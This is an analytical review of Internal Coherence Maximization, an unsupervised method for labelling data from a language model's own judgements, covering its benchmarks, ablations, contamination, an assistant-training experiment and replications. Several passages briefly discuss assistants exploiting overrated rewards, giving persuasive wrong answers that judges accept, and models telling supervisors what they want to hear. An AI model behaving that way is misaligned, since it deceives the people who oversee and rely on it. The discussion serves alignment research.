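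Other implementations do not always use these values. ecosyste.ms' *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (2025) lists an independent implementation by Asankhaya Sharma that defaults to an α of 100, a starting temperature of 3, a floor of 0.001, a cooling rate of 0.98 and 20 starting labels. Its sample commands also run ICM on an instruction-tuned model, whereas the paper applies ICM to base models. Results from that program are therefore weak evidence about the published method. Copying the published settings may not be enough either. Shrivastava and colleagues confirmed their settings with the ICM researchers and still could not reproduce the results. They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts that may have lowered accuracy.

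### How mutual predictability differs from probability

In P(D), ICM conditions each label on all the others, including those that come after it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows that P(D) therefore differs from the probability that the model gives to the labelling as a whole. To find that probability, the model predicts label 1 with no examples, label 2 given label 1, label 3 given labels 1 and 2, and so on. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to what the paper calls coherence.

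Mutual predictability can miss a difference that coherence detects, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to two claims both being false and a 1% probability to both being true. Coherence gives −0.01 for labelling both False and −4.6 for labelling both True. Mutual predictability gives both labellings the perfect score of 0, because each label makes the other certain. Labels can thus support one another in a circle even when the model assigns them a low probability together. Qiu and colleagues point to a similar dispute in philosophy over reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements of particular cases until they agree. Some philosophers worry that this is circular because the support runs in both directions.

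Mutual predictability also takes more compute. A language model processes text from left to right, so one pass over a long prompt gives the probability of each label given the earlier ones, while P(D) needs a separate prompt for each label. Qiu and colleagues give this as the reason ICM is restricted to tasks with a few possible answers, such as multiple choice. They use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling, which can handle free-form answers. It repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer from the model, given the current answers to all the other questions. ICM's steps 2 and 3 are similar, except that ICM takes the most probable label instead of drawing one at random, and then tests the result against the overall score.

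The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect methods like this to work. It proves that, when a few correct labels are available, preferring answers with high coherence under a model's predictions optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. It also proves that the bound is tightest for the model whose predictions are closest to the process that generated the true answers. Qiu and colleagues describe ICM as a closely related variant of coherence, so the guarantee doesn't extend to ICM's score without further argument.

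### The version for long texts

Every labelled example has to fit into the prompt, so the basic algorithm fails on long inputs. For Alpaca, about 160 examples fit, out of a training set of 2,048. A single example from the data that companies use to train assistants can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read). The basic algorithm also labels one example at a time, which is slow. In the revised paper, Wen and colleagues describe a scalable variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning:

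1. Have the model label the whole dataset without any examples in the prompt, and repair the contradictions.
2. Split the dataset at random into several parts, called folds, keeping claims that constrain each other in the same fold.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on the labels of all the other folds, have that copy relabel the fold, and repair the contradictions.
4. Put the folds back together, fine-tune the model on the new labels, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

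Training on folds approximates mutual predictability with far fewer runs. Predicting each label from all the others by fine-tuning would take one training run per label, so 5,000 examples would need 5,000 runs on 4,999 examples each. Ten folds need only ten runs on 4,500 examples each, and these can run in parallel. The paper gives the number of runs as the dataset size divided by the number of folds, but its pseudocode trains one model per fold. Linked claims need to stay in the same fold because a model trained on "A is better than B" could infer the label of "B is better than A" without evaluating either response.

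The repair is also simpler. Within each group of linked claims, the algorithm keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. If the model gives 0.95 to "A is better than B" being True and 0.80 to "B is better than A" being True, the first label stays and the second becomes False. The algorithm makes these changes whether or not they raise the score, so it always removes the contradiction, but one confident mistake can overturn correct labels elsewhere in its group.

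The variant has the same aim as the basic algorithm but uses little of its method. It never computes U(D), has no temperature, and never rejects a label. It also starts from the model's unaided guesses on the whole dataset, one of the starting points from which the basic search often got stuck. Relabelling whole folds at once may make it easier to escape a bad start, though this is not clear from the description of the algorithm.

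The pseudocode also works against the purpose of the folds by fine-tuning the model on all the labels at the end of each round and starting the next round's copies from that model. From the second round on, each copy has already trained on the old labels of the fold it is about to relabel, so it is more likely to repeat them, including mistakes. Starting every copy from the original base model would avoid this.

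## Experiments on benchmarks with known answers

Wen and colleagues first tested ICM on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, which cover school maths, common misconceptions and preferences between two replies. They withheld the golden labels while the algorithm ran, then used them to grade the result.

### Three tasks and two models

Language models wrote the GSM8K solutions. A solution's golden label depends on its reasoning as well as its final number, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the intermediate steps with those in the benchmark. Any mistakes it made went into the golden labels, so even a perfect judge of maths might score below 100%.

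The Alpaca task is to choose the better of two replies, which is a matter of opinion. The researchers used the majority choice of four raters as the golden label for each test example. Each training example has only one person's choice, so for this task they compared ICM with single human labels instead of golden labels.

The experiments used two base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. GSM8K had 2,560 training examples and 2,971 test examples, TruthfulQA had 2,560 and 1,000, and Alpaca had 2,048 and 933. After ICM labelled the training examples, the model learned from them either through many-shot prompting, with as many labelled examples as would fit in the prompt, or through three passes of fine-tuning.

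The simplest baseline is zero-shot prompting, which means asking the base model directly. Even with a prompt that Anthropic had refined to make base models behave like assistants, accuracy was close to guessing on GSM8K and Alpaca and not much better on TruthfulQA. The researchers also tried chat models, which have had extensive further training on human demonstrations and ratings. The revised paper adds two comparisons. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every training example ten times, and the Llama models learned from the majority answers. The second is contrast-consistent search (CCS), the 2022 probing method.

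### Accuracy compared with golden labels

The table gives accuracy on the test sets in per cent. The figures after the ± signs are the spread over three runs.

| Source of the answers or labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked directly | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
| Labels from one person per example | – | – | 65.5 ± 0.6 |
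| Golden labels | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | – |
| ICM | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 0.7 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within 1.1 points of golden labels, which on TruthfulQA is 11 answers out of 1,000. ICM therefore roughly matched golden labels at this amount of training data. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that golden labels gained about 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca with roughly 30,000 training examples, while the simple unsupervised methods they tried gained much less or nothing.

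ICM's most impressive-sounding result is on Alpaca, where it beat human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. A score near 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of test questions alone, and the spread over three runs doesn't include this. ICM probably did at least as well as the human labels, but its lead is uncertain. The labels are also a low standard for human supervision, since each pair was judged by a single crowdworker, while the test itself relies on four.

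GPT-4o's labels were worse than ICM's on every task, although GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human labels. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as one person's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data behind commercial models may limit how well those models can judge helpfulness. The largest gap, nine points on TruthfulQA, is harder to interpret because GPT-4o labelled each answer separately, while ICM used a consistency rule built from the golden labels.

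CCS did far worse than ICM, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best accuracy across all layers and both directions of the probe, which requires golden labels to identify. They attribute the weakness of CCS to its reliance on logical consistency, which many features other than truth can satisfy, and say that mutual predictability addresses the problem. But the comparison is also between a small probe and a fully fine-tuned model. When Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe inspired by mutual predictability, it did about as well as CCS on the datasets they tried, so some of the gap may come from fine-tuning.

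ICM also beat the chat models by a large margin. In their original announcement, Wen and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, Llama's chat model had not trained directly on these tasks. In the revised paper they argue almost the opposite, that developers have probably optimized chat models heavily for such popular benchmarks. They give no direct evidence for either claim. ICM's better performance is not surprising, since it had thousands of unlabelled examples of each task to work from and the chat model had only the question.

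### Changing one part at a time

To find out why the method works, the researchers ran several ablations, changing or removing one part of the method at a time and measuring the effect.

One worry was that a model might learn equally well from any set of labels that is, say, 80% correct, in which case its final score would reveal little about how ICM chooses labels. To test this, the researchers made sets of labels as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random. In many-shot prompting, the Llama models always did substantially better with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels ICM chooses fit the model's own understanding of the task, since ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would make anyway. Random errors clash with that understanding and may leave the model less sure what "True" means.

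This seems at odds with the 2023 experiments, in which students easily overcame random errors but struggled with systematic ones. Those students learned through fine-tuning, which can average out random errors over many examples, whereas here the labels were in a prompt. The ablation is good evidence that it matters which labels are wrong, as well as how many. It also points to a weakness, since nothing prompts the model to correct labels that share its own mistakes.

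Another worry was that ICM's results depended on lucky initial labels. All eight random labels are wrong in only about one in 256 starts, so the researchers might never have seen such a case. They tested three kinds of start on TruthfulQA with the 8B model: golden labels, random labels and entirely wrong labels. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs, which suggests that a few correct labels add very little when the model already has the concept. Entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, so ICM does not depend on a lucky start, at least on this task. The search can recover because it can revisit early mistakes. The TruthfulQA consistency rule may also have helped, because correcting one answer forces changes to the others for the same question.

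The last ablation, removing logical consistency, did much more damage on Alpaca than on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search almost always ended with every label the same. Accuracy there stays below 70% even with ICM, so the model's judgments of which reply is better may be too weak to outweigh its tendency to repeat one label. Wen and colleagues report that without the consistency term the best runs are often as good as before, but the results vary more. This variation is a problem for someone with no golden labels, who can't tell which run is best, although a run that labels everything "True" is easy to spot.

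The ablation is only indirect evidence for the researchers' view that mutual predictability matters most, because it removed consistency and didn't test what happens without mutual predictability. A commenter on the forum version of Wen and colleagues' announcement, who was mentoring follow-up experiments, later reported becoming more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the results.

### Larger models

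ICM can only draw out what a model has already learned, so its results might be expected to improve as models do. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8B model and performed comparably to them with the 70B model. Improvement with model size matters for supervising stronger models, but this is a comparison on one benchmark, and ICM matched golden labels on GSM8K even with the 8B model. The trend may also differ by task. In the 2023 experiments, students recovered more of the performance gap as they grew larger on language benchmarks, but less in chess.

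### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, to match the taste of an imagined person who likes poems about the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With the 70B model, ICM did no better than random guessing.

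A larger model or a better search would not fix this, because neither the poems nor the prompt includes the person's preference. Suppose a second person dislikes poems about the sun. Both people would give ICM the same poems and the same question, so it has no way to produce different labels for them. Any label that is right for one person is wrong for the other, so ICM's accuracy averaged over the two must be 50%.

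ICM could well give the sun labels a high score if its search ever found them. Mutual predictability rewards labels that a model can predict confidently from the other labels, and a model could probably do that after reading dozens of examples in which the sun poem wins. The same is true of labels that favour rhyming or shorter poems. The score measures whether the labels follow some concept the model can recognise, which may not be the one the person had in mind. The search tends to settle on the concept most salient to the model, given the examples and the wording of the claim.

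This matters more for assistants than for maths. A company may want its assistant to follow rules that no model could guess, such as which legal questions to decline. ICM can use those rules if they are in the task description. Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a constitution, a list of principles that people write. ICM would label which of two replies better follows a principle, and those labels would train a reward model. People would still need to check that the model interprets each principle as intended, and the researchers suggest scalable oversight for this. ICM does not remove the need for human supervision here, because checking how a model interprets "be honest" on tasks that people can't evaluate is a large part of the original problem.

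### Leaked labels and memorised answers

The researchers did not trust their results at first because the scores seemed "clearly too good to be true" and were close to those from training on the actual labels. To make sure they had not accidentally used the labels, they reran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also ran the algorithm on a new file containing a copy of the data without labels. One coauthor then replicated the findings with a different codebase and a different model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

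These are sensible checks, and the separate codebase is the most convincing because it would not share a simple programming error. The poem test also helps a little, because ICM should have beaten chance on the poems if the golden labels had been leaking into it through shared code. However, the copied file would not expose the problem with the TruthfulQA consistency rule if it kept the groupings that came from the golden labels.

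Contamination, which the 2023 paper called pretraining leakage, is a separate problem. Wen and colleagues could not search Llama's training text, so they argue indirectly that the base models would be unlikely to score close to guessing on direct questions if they had memorised the answers. This argument is weaker than it looks because ICM was designed to elicit knowledge that base models fail to show when asked directly, and memorised answers could stay hidden in the same way.

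The paper also notes that its true-or-false versions of GSM8K and TruthfulQA differ from the original format. This helps against word-for-word memorisation. But a model that remembers the final answer to a GSM8K problem can still reject a solution that ends with another number, and many TruthfulQA claims are close to the benchmark's own answers.

They next argue that Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has serious contamination on benchmarks and Llama does not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found this pattern on competition-style maths. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in a benchmark called MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, and Llama 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, released too late for either model to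 have trained on it, neither completed any problem exactly. This is good evidence that Llama memorised little of MATH-500. The comparison doesn't cover GSM8K or TruthfulQA, and it used the 8B Llama model, while ICM's TruthfulQA and Alpaca results come from the 70B one.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers, who could search the training text, counted a test example as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token runs that also appeared in that text. By this measure 41% of GSM8K was contaminated, but they estimated that this had raised scores on the benchmark by no more than 1.3 points. The estimate is reassuring, though it is for the ordinary version of GSM8K, in which the model solves the problem itself. There is less evidence on TruthfulQA. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists it among the contaminated test sets for Llama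 2 13B, an older model, which is a reason for suspicion but not direct evidence about Llama 3.1.

Even with contamination, the comparison between ICM and golden labels would be fair, because both methods use the same model. But contamination would make the task easier for ICM, since the model could recall answers instead of working them out. It couldn't do this on questions that people have not yet solved.

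### Tasks where nobody knows the answers

Benchmarks with known answers are a fair test of whether a method fails. If ICM had done badly on grade-school maths, there would be little reason to trust it on anything harder. Good results are weaker evidence that it will work as intended, because the benchmarks are easier than the tasks it is meant for, partly as a result of having known answers.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the stress tests, describes three such differences. Benchmarks often contain nothing that stands out to the model more than truth does. They have roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, and every example has a definite answer that the model can give. Shrivastava and colleagues say the same of the datasets in the ICM experiments. In real use, someone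 looking for malicious code would search through mostly harmless code, and a researcher might ask vague conceptual questions that the model can't answer, which ICM would still label "True" or "False".

Known answers also help researchers while they develop a method. Wen and colleagues set the weight α without golden labels, but they say that starting with eight labels worked well in practice, which they could hardly have known without measuring accuracy. This is normal in machine learning and doesn't undermine the results on these benchmarks. But anyone applying ICM to a task without an answer key has no direct way to check that the same settings still work. On the poems, for example, researchers needed golden labels to find that ICM did no better than random guessing.

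The hardest limitation to remove is that people wrote the answer keys. On GSM8K, the correct label and the label a careful person would give are nearly always the same, so a high score doesn't show which of the two ICM has found. TruthfulQA separates the truth from popular misconceptions, but not from the beliefs of the people who wrote its answers, and Alpaca's golden labels are human opinions. A model that labelled every claim according to what a well-informed person would say could do just as well on all three benchmarks, but it would repeat well-informed people's mistakes on questions they get wrong.

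## Experiments meant to stand for superhuman models

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a task that people do badly but that has known answers. The model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and decides which the man is more likely to have written. The posts come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a 2006 collection that records each author's gender. The correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a model that only predicted what a careful reader would say would score no higher than careful readers do.

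The researchers explain that they want to find out how well base models can already guess gender, not to make AI better at it.

### Guessing which blogger is a man

As with Alpaca, each pair of posts comes with two opposite claims that cannot both be True. The researchers put the ICM-labelled training pairs in the prompt of the 70B Llama base model.

For the human baseline, the researchers used the freelance marketplace Upwork to hire five native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. All five labelled 48 training pairs, later used as examples in a prompt, and 100 test pairs, used to estimate human accuracy. The annotators never broke the consistency rule, but they were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

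The model got 79.7% of the test pairs right with ICM's labels in the prompt and 80.5% with golden labels. It did worse with the annotators' labels, and so did a commercial chat model with no examples. The chat model's lower score may be weak evidence about human supervision in general, since developers may train assistants not to guess personal details about an author.

Wen and colleagues don't report a PGR for this task, but the 2023 formula works on their figures if the annotators take the place of the weak supervisor:

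PGR = (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60) = 19.7 / 20.5 ≈ 0.96

That is higher than the best median in the 2023 experiments, which was nearly 0.8. But ICM never used the annotators' labels, so this is not a weak-to-strong result in the 2023 sense. The student in that sense was the model prompted with the 48 human-labelled pairs, which scored well below ICM.

The human score also has little effect on the PGR. An estimate from 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so the annotators' true accuracy could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, and the PGR would range from 0.97 to 0.92. The PGR is close to 1 because ICM and golden labels scored within a point of each other, as they did on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

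The ceiling matters more. Wen and colleagues measured it only by prompting, and Shrivastava and colleagues point out that there are no fine-tuning results for this task. Fine-tuning on many golden labels might raise the ceiling, as it did on GSM8K and Alpaca. If the ceiling reached 85% and ICM's performance stayed the same, the PGR would fall to 0.79.

### A low bar for "superhuman"

Wen and colleagues describe the base model as strongly superhuman at this task. They compared it with five freelancers who had no feedback on their answers and, as far as the description shows, no practice. People who had studied a few hundred posts with the answers might do much better, but nobody tested this.

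The annotators might also have been more accurate if they had voted as a group. The training figure of 53.8% matches 129 correct answers out of 240 (five people times 48 pairs), so it is probably an average over individual answers. If the 60% is also an average, a majority vote could have beaten it. Five people who are each right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would reach about 68% by majority vote. The gain would be smaller in practice because real annotators tend to misjudge the same posts. The researchers did use a majority vote for the Alpaca test set.

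Some of the model's lead over people also does not come from ICM. In the original experiment, the base model scored about 65% when asked directly, already above the annotators, and Shrivastava and colleagues later measured about 75%.

Even so, ICM's labels must have followed something closer to the truth than these annotators' opinions. The annotators' guesses were only 60% accurate, so a search that had settled on "what people would guess" should have scored about 60% too, but ICM's labels led to nearly 80% accuracy. None of the three earlier benchmarks could show this.

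The task has no wrong answer that people agree on. The annotators were close to guessing, so their mistakes had no strong pattern for the model to learn. Alignment researchers worry about a different case, in which a capable model knows exactly what its supervisors believe and the supervisors are wrong. In the comments on the forum version of Wen and colleagues' announcement, the researcher mentoring follow-up experiments wrote that his excitement about the method would depend on how it copes when an AI knows what people want to hear and believes something else.

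The skill is also narrow, and the model probably acquired it from ordinary text. Many people mention online that they are husbands, mothers or sons, and a model that predicts their writing well will learn how men and women tend to write. The skill is therefore unlike the unwritten knowledge that Burns and colleagues thought could be much harder to draw out. The posts could also be in Llama's training text, which the paper's discussion of contamination doesn't cover.

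Anyone can check an answer on this task by looking up the author, which is how the researchers know the model is better than people. The tasks they have in mind, such as those involving a million lines of unfamiliar code, can't be checked this way. Wen and colleagues write in the abstract of "tasks" on which models are strongly superhuman, but they tested only this one.

### An assistant trained without human preference labels

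The other experiment is much larger. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ICM could replace human labels in the process that companies use to build assistants, and they ran it on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The procedure had five steps:

1. Assemble 5,000 pairs of responses, each with the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".
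2. Label the pairs with the version of ICM for long texts, using Claude 4 Sonnet's base model, and fine-tune that model on the labels to make a reward model.
3. Train another reward model on the same pairs with production-grade human labels, the quality Anthropic uses for its commercial models.
4. Train one assistant against each reward model by reinforcement learning, on a mix of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task followed by a score.
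5. Have both assistants respond to the prompts in RewardBench, a public benchmark, and score the responses with a production-grade reward model built on Claude 4 Opus.

On average the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained on ICM's labels did better on chat and safety prompts and worse on maths and coding. The researchers suspect that human labels are better on maths and code because those tasks have clear right answers. If so, ICM did best where human judgement is vaguest, which is mildly encouraging for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Another possibility is that chat and safety depend on concepts the base model already has, while some of the maths and coding labels taught the model something new.

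Training against the ICM reward model was also faster, about 2.5 times as fast on two groups of chat prompts. A faster start is a large advantage when training stops at a fixed number of episodes, but a slower assistant might catch up or overtake if training continued.

This experiment is good evidence that the method works on realistic data. The conversations were long and varied, and the researchers say that the production data was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text, which removes one of the doubts about the public benchmarks. The experiment is weak evidence about superhuman models, because people can judge fairly well how helpful an assistant is, and the human labels gave better results on maths and code.

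### The reward models compared directly

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues compare the reward models themselves, before any assistant has trained on them. Here they use RewardBench as its designers intended. Each test item has a better and a worse response, and the reward model is correct if it gives the better one a higher score. The average accuracy of the ICM reward models rose with both the size of the model and the amount of unlabelled data:

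| Base model | ICM labels on 512 pairs | ICM labels on 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The researchers first consider tasks where human labels are so expensive that a company might have only 512. A reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but in either case Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy with 512 human labels works out at between 0.73 and 0.75, while ICM reached 0.74 on 512 pairs. For the stronger model, the advantage therefore seems to come entirely from having about ten times as many examples. That advantage still matters, because unlabelled examples are cheap and ICM can label as many as a company can afford to process.

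Against reward models trained on 5,000 human labels, ICM remained slightly ahead for Claude 3.5 Haiku but fell behind on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, hard chat comparisons and maths, where most of the reward models were close to guessing but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66.

Wen and colleagues find this unsurprising for a method limited to what the model already knows. They still expect unsupervised methods to beat human supervision once models are broadly superhuman. In this comparison the stronger model benefited more from human labels than the weaker one, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The argument for ICM depends on the opposite eventually happening, when models become so capable that human labels are mostly noise to them, a point Claude 4 Sonnet had evidently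 not reached.

Surprisingly, a less accurate reward model produced an equally good assistant. This may be because RewardBench measures how a reward model ranks fixed pairs of responses, whereas reinforcement learning depends on how it scores the assistant's own responses, which change during training. The assistant learns to repeat whatever the reward model overrates. In the same forum discussion, a reader worried that reward models trained on a model's own labels would be overconfident and therefore easier to exploit. The mentor of the follow-up experiments replied that confidence matters much less than whether the reward model ranks very bad responses above very good ones. RewardBench accuracy is only a rough measure of this, because its pairs don't include the strange responses an assistant may produce during training.

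### A judge that may rest on human labels

The equal average depends on scores from the Claude 4 Opus reward model, and Wen and colleagues don't explain how Anthropic trained it. According to its system card, Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless using human feedback, Constitutional AI (in which a model judges responses against written principles) and the training of selected character traits, so a "production-grade" reward model from the same period probably learned at least partly from human preferences.

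If the judge learned from the same kind of labels as the human-supervised reward model, it would tend to share that model's preferences, and a tie would understate how well the ICM assistant did. But the judge also came from the same family as the base model that produced ICM's labels. The two models probably learned from much of the same text and may judge replies in similar ways, including making the same mistakes, which would favour the ICM assistant. The reported results don't show which effect is larger.

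Human raters could have compared the two assistants as a partial check. For many maths and coding prompts, researchers could also have checked final answers or run the code instead of using a judge.

The more basic problem is that the judge cannot reveal what its own training missed. If an assistant had learned to give persuasive wrong answers that human raters accept, a judge trained on those raters' choices would probably accept them too. The experimenters could also grade the student with a stronger model, Claude 4 Opus, the more capable of the two Claude 4 models, which won't be possible when the student is the most capable system available.

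### How the claim changed between versions

The assistant experiment in the January 2026 revision replaced a different one in the original June 2025 paper. In the original, Wen and colleagues used smaller, older models and reported a clear win.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Assistant built on | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
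| Preference data | Alpaca, or the production data for the released Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5,000 pairs |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model | Production Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| ICM reward model against the human-supervised one | Better on RewardBench | Worse on average with 5,000 pairs |
| ICM assistant against the human-supervised one | Preferred by the judge | Equal on average, better on chat and safety, worse on maths and code |

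In the original abstract, Wen and colleagues wrote that "Both the reward model and the assistant outperform their human-supervised counterparts." The revised abstract omits the claim about the reward model and says that the assistant matches its counterpart on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic researchers teach language models to fine-tune themselves* reported that, in the original results, the assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart.

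The June finding could still be right, since ICM remains slightly ahead of human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the revised paper's appendix. The simplest reading is that ICM can beat human labels on a weaker model but no longer does so overall on a stronger one. If that is right, the revised paper's weaker claim is the more relevant one, because ICM is meant for models stronger than any of these.

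The revision also adds the variant that trains on folds, which removes the limit on long inputs that the researchers acknowledged in June. The claims about GSM8K, TruthfulQA, Alpaca and the gender task are essentially unchanged.

Wen and colleagues are still generous to the method when they write in the revised abstract that it "can improve the training of frontier LMs". An equal average is an improvement only if cheaper labels count as one, or if chat and safety matter more than maths and code. In June 2026 Anthropic's blog announcement still had the original claim that the Haiku assistant outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. Readers who know the work from the blog or press coverage will therefore have a stronger impression of it than the current paper supports.

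### Use in released models

There is no known public evidence that Anthropic has used ICM to train a released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published about a year after the first version of the ICM paper, describes the training process without mentioning the method. Anthropic also says there that it uses crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so people were still choosing between responses. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text used to train the same model, which could describe preferences from either people or models.

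The lack of a mention is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use ICM, because companies describe their training in very general terms. It could use a related method under another name, or apply ICM only to certain kinds of data. But the published results don't give it a strong reason to drop human labels, since the labels it already has did better on maths and coding. Methods that work in research can also fail in production training, as Anthropic researchers found with a weak-to-strong method devised by AI agents.

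## Replications and simpler methods

ICM's developers reported its headline scores, which measure how well the whole algorithm performs, not how much each part contributes. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues listed five possible explanations for those scores: the random labels ICM starts from, the reuse of early labels as examples for later ones, the tendency to label easy cases before hard ones, the consistency rules, and the search for mutually predictable labels. They then built low-compute methods from the first four and ran them on ICM's datasets, with the same Llama base models and similar settings.

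They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with golden labels. This is the PGR from 2023, with the model's zero-shot accuracy in place of the weak supervisor's accuracy.

### Random labels in the prompt

The simplest method puts a few training examples in the prompt before the question, with half labeled True and half False at random. Although these labels carry no information about the right answers, two such examples closed between 53% and 93% of the gap to many-shot prompting with golden labels, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy within a point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

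This is probably because the examples show the model what kind of question it is facing and what form the answer should take, and the model can do much of the rest alone. On GSM8K, though, accuracy with random labels stopped improving at about 61% with four examples, while accuracy with golden labels kept rising to about 68% with sixteen. At guessing a blogger's gender, the model did clearly worse with random labels than when asked directly.

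### Bootstrapping, confidence and consistency

Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own answers. For the tests with prompts, Shrivastava and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Ask the base model directly about a random batch of training examples and record its answers.
2. Put eight of those examples in a prompt, four that the model called True and four that it called False, and have it label a new batch.
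3. Put 128 of the new examples in a prompt, again half and half, and ask the test questions.

Each round gives the model better examples than the round before. On TruthfulQA, every round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with golden labels, while accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve much until the second round. Using more rounds or longer prompts raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points at most.

To imitate ICM's tendency to accept easy examples first, a variant keeps only the answers the model is most confident about, 64 True and 64 False from each batch of 512. The most confident quarter of the model's unaided answers was much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA but only slightly more accurate on the other two benchmarks. The variant helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but with more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping. Labelling easy cases first is therefore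 probably a minor part of ICM's success.

Enforcing consistency had a larger effect. For Alpaca, the method marks the higher-rated of two opposite claims True and the other False. For GSM8K, it marks the model's highest-rated solution True, along with every other solution that has the same final answer, and marks the rest False. Suppose the model gives three solutions a 70%, 40% and 60% chance of being correct, and their final answers are 12, 12 and 15. Labeling each solution separately would give True, False and True, which accepts two different answers to one problem. The method changes the labels to True, True and False. If the model gives no solution more than a 50% chance of being correct, the method marks them all False.

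The researchers applied these rules only to training labels, because someone using the method later may have just one answer to judge. A simple method, fine-tuning on the model's unaided answers after making them consistent, almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

Combining bootstrapping with consistency gave the best results, recovering 83–100% of the gap to golden many-shot prompting. The researchers also fine-tuned the model in stages. The model labeled 512 examples, they trained it on them, and the updated model labeled the next 512. With this procedure, consistent bootstrapping recovered 91–99% of the gap to golden fine-tuning, compared with 62–96% for labels from random few-shot prompts.

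On these benchmarks, most of ICM's gain is available without its compute-heavy search. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing the gap to a few thousand golden labels on datasets like GSM8K and Alpaca "is not a very high bar". Mutual predictability may still be useful. In bootstrapping, the model chooses each label after reading earlier ones, so the labels will tend to predict one another even though nobody computes a score for this.

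The two approaches also differ less in practice than in theory. The version of ICM for long texts is close to consistent bootstrapping, but uses fine-tuning instead of prompts. Wen and colleagues used this version to train the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, so ICM's most realistic result is better evidence for bootstrapping than for the search in the main algorithm.

### What changes with 30,000 examples

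When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on golden labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. Most of the unsupervised methods did not improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start, instead of relabelling during training, prevented the collapse, but the methods based on random examples and bootstrapping still did no better than with the small training set.

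The researchers think that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting its existing knowledge. Golden labels come from outside the model, so some of them contradict its judgements and can correct them. Labels that the model generates can only reflect its existing judgement, with some help from the consistency rules. Once a few thousand of these have made the task clear, another 28,000 mostly repeat the same judgements, including the mistakes. If that is right, the score at which the unsupervised methods level off is a rough estimate of the model's existing knowledge, and the further 10 points come from new learning.

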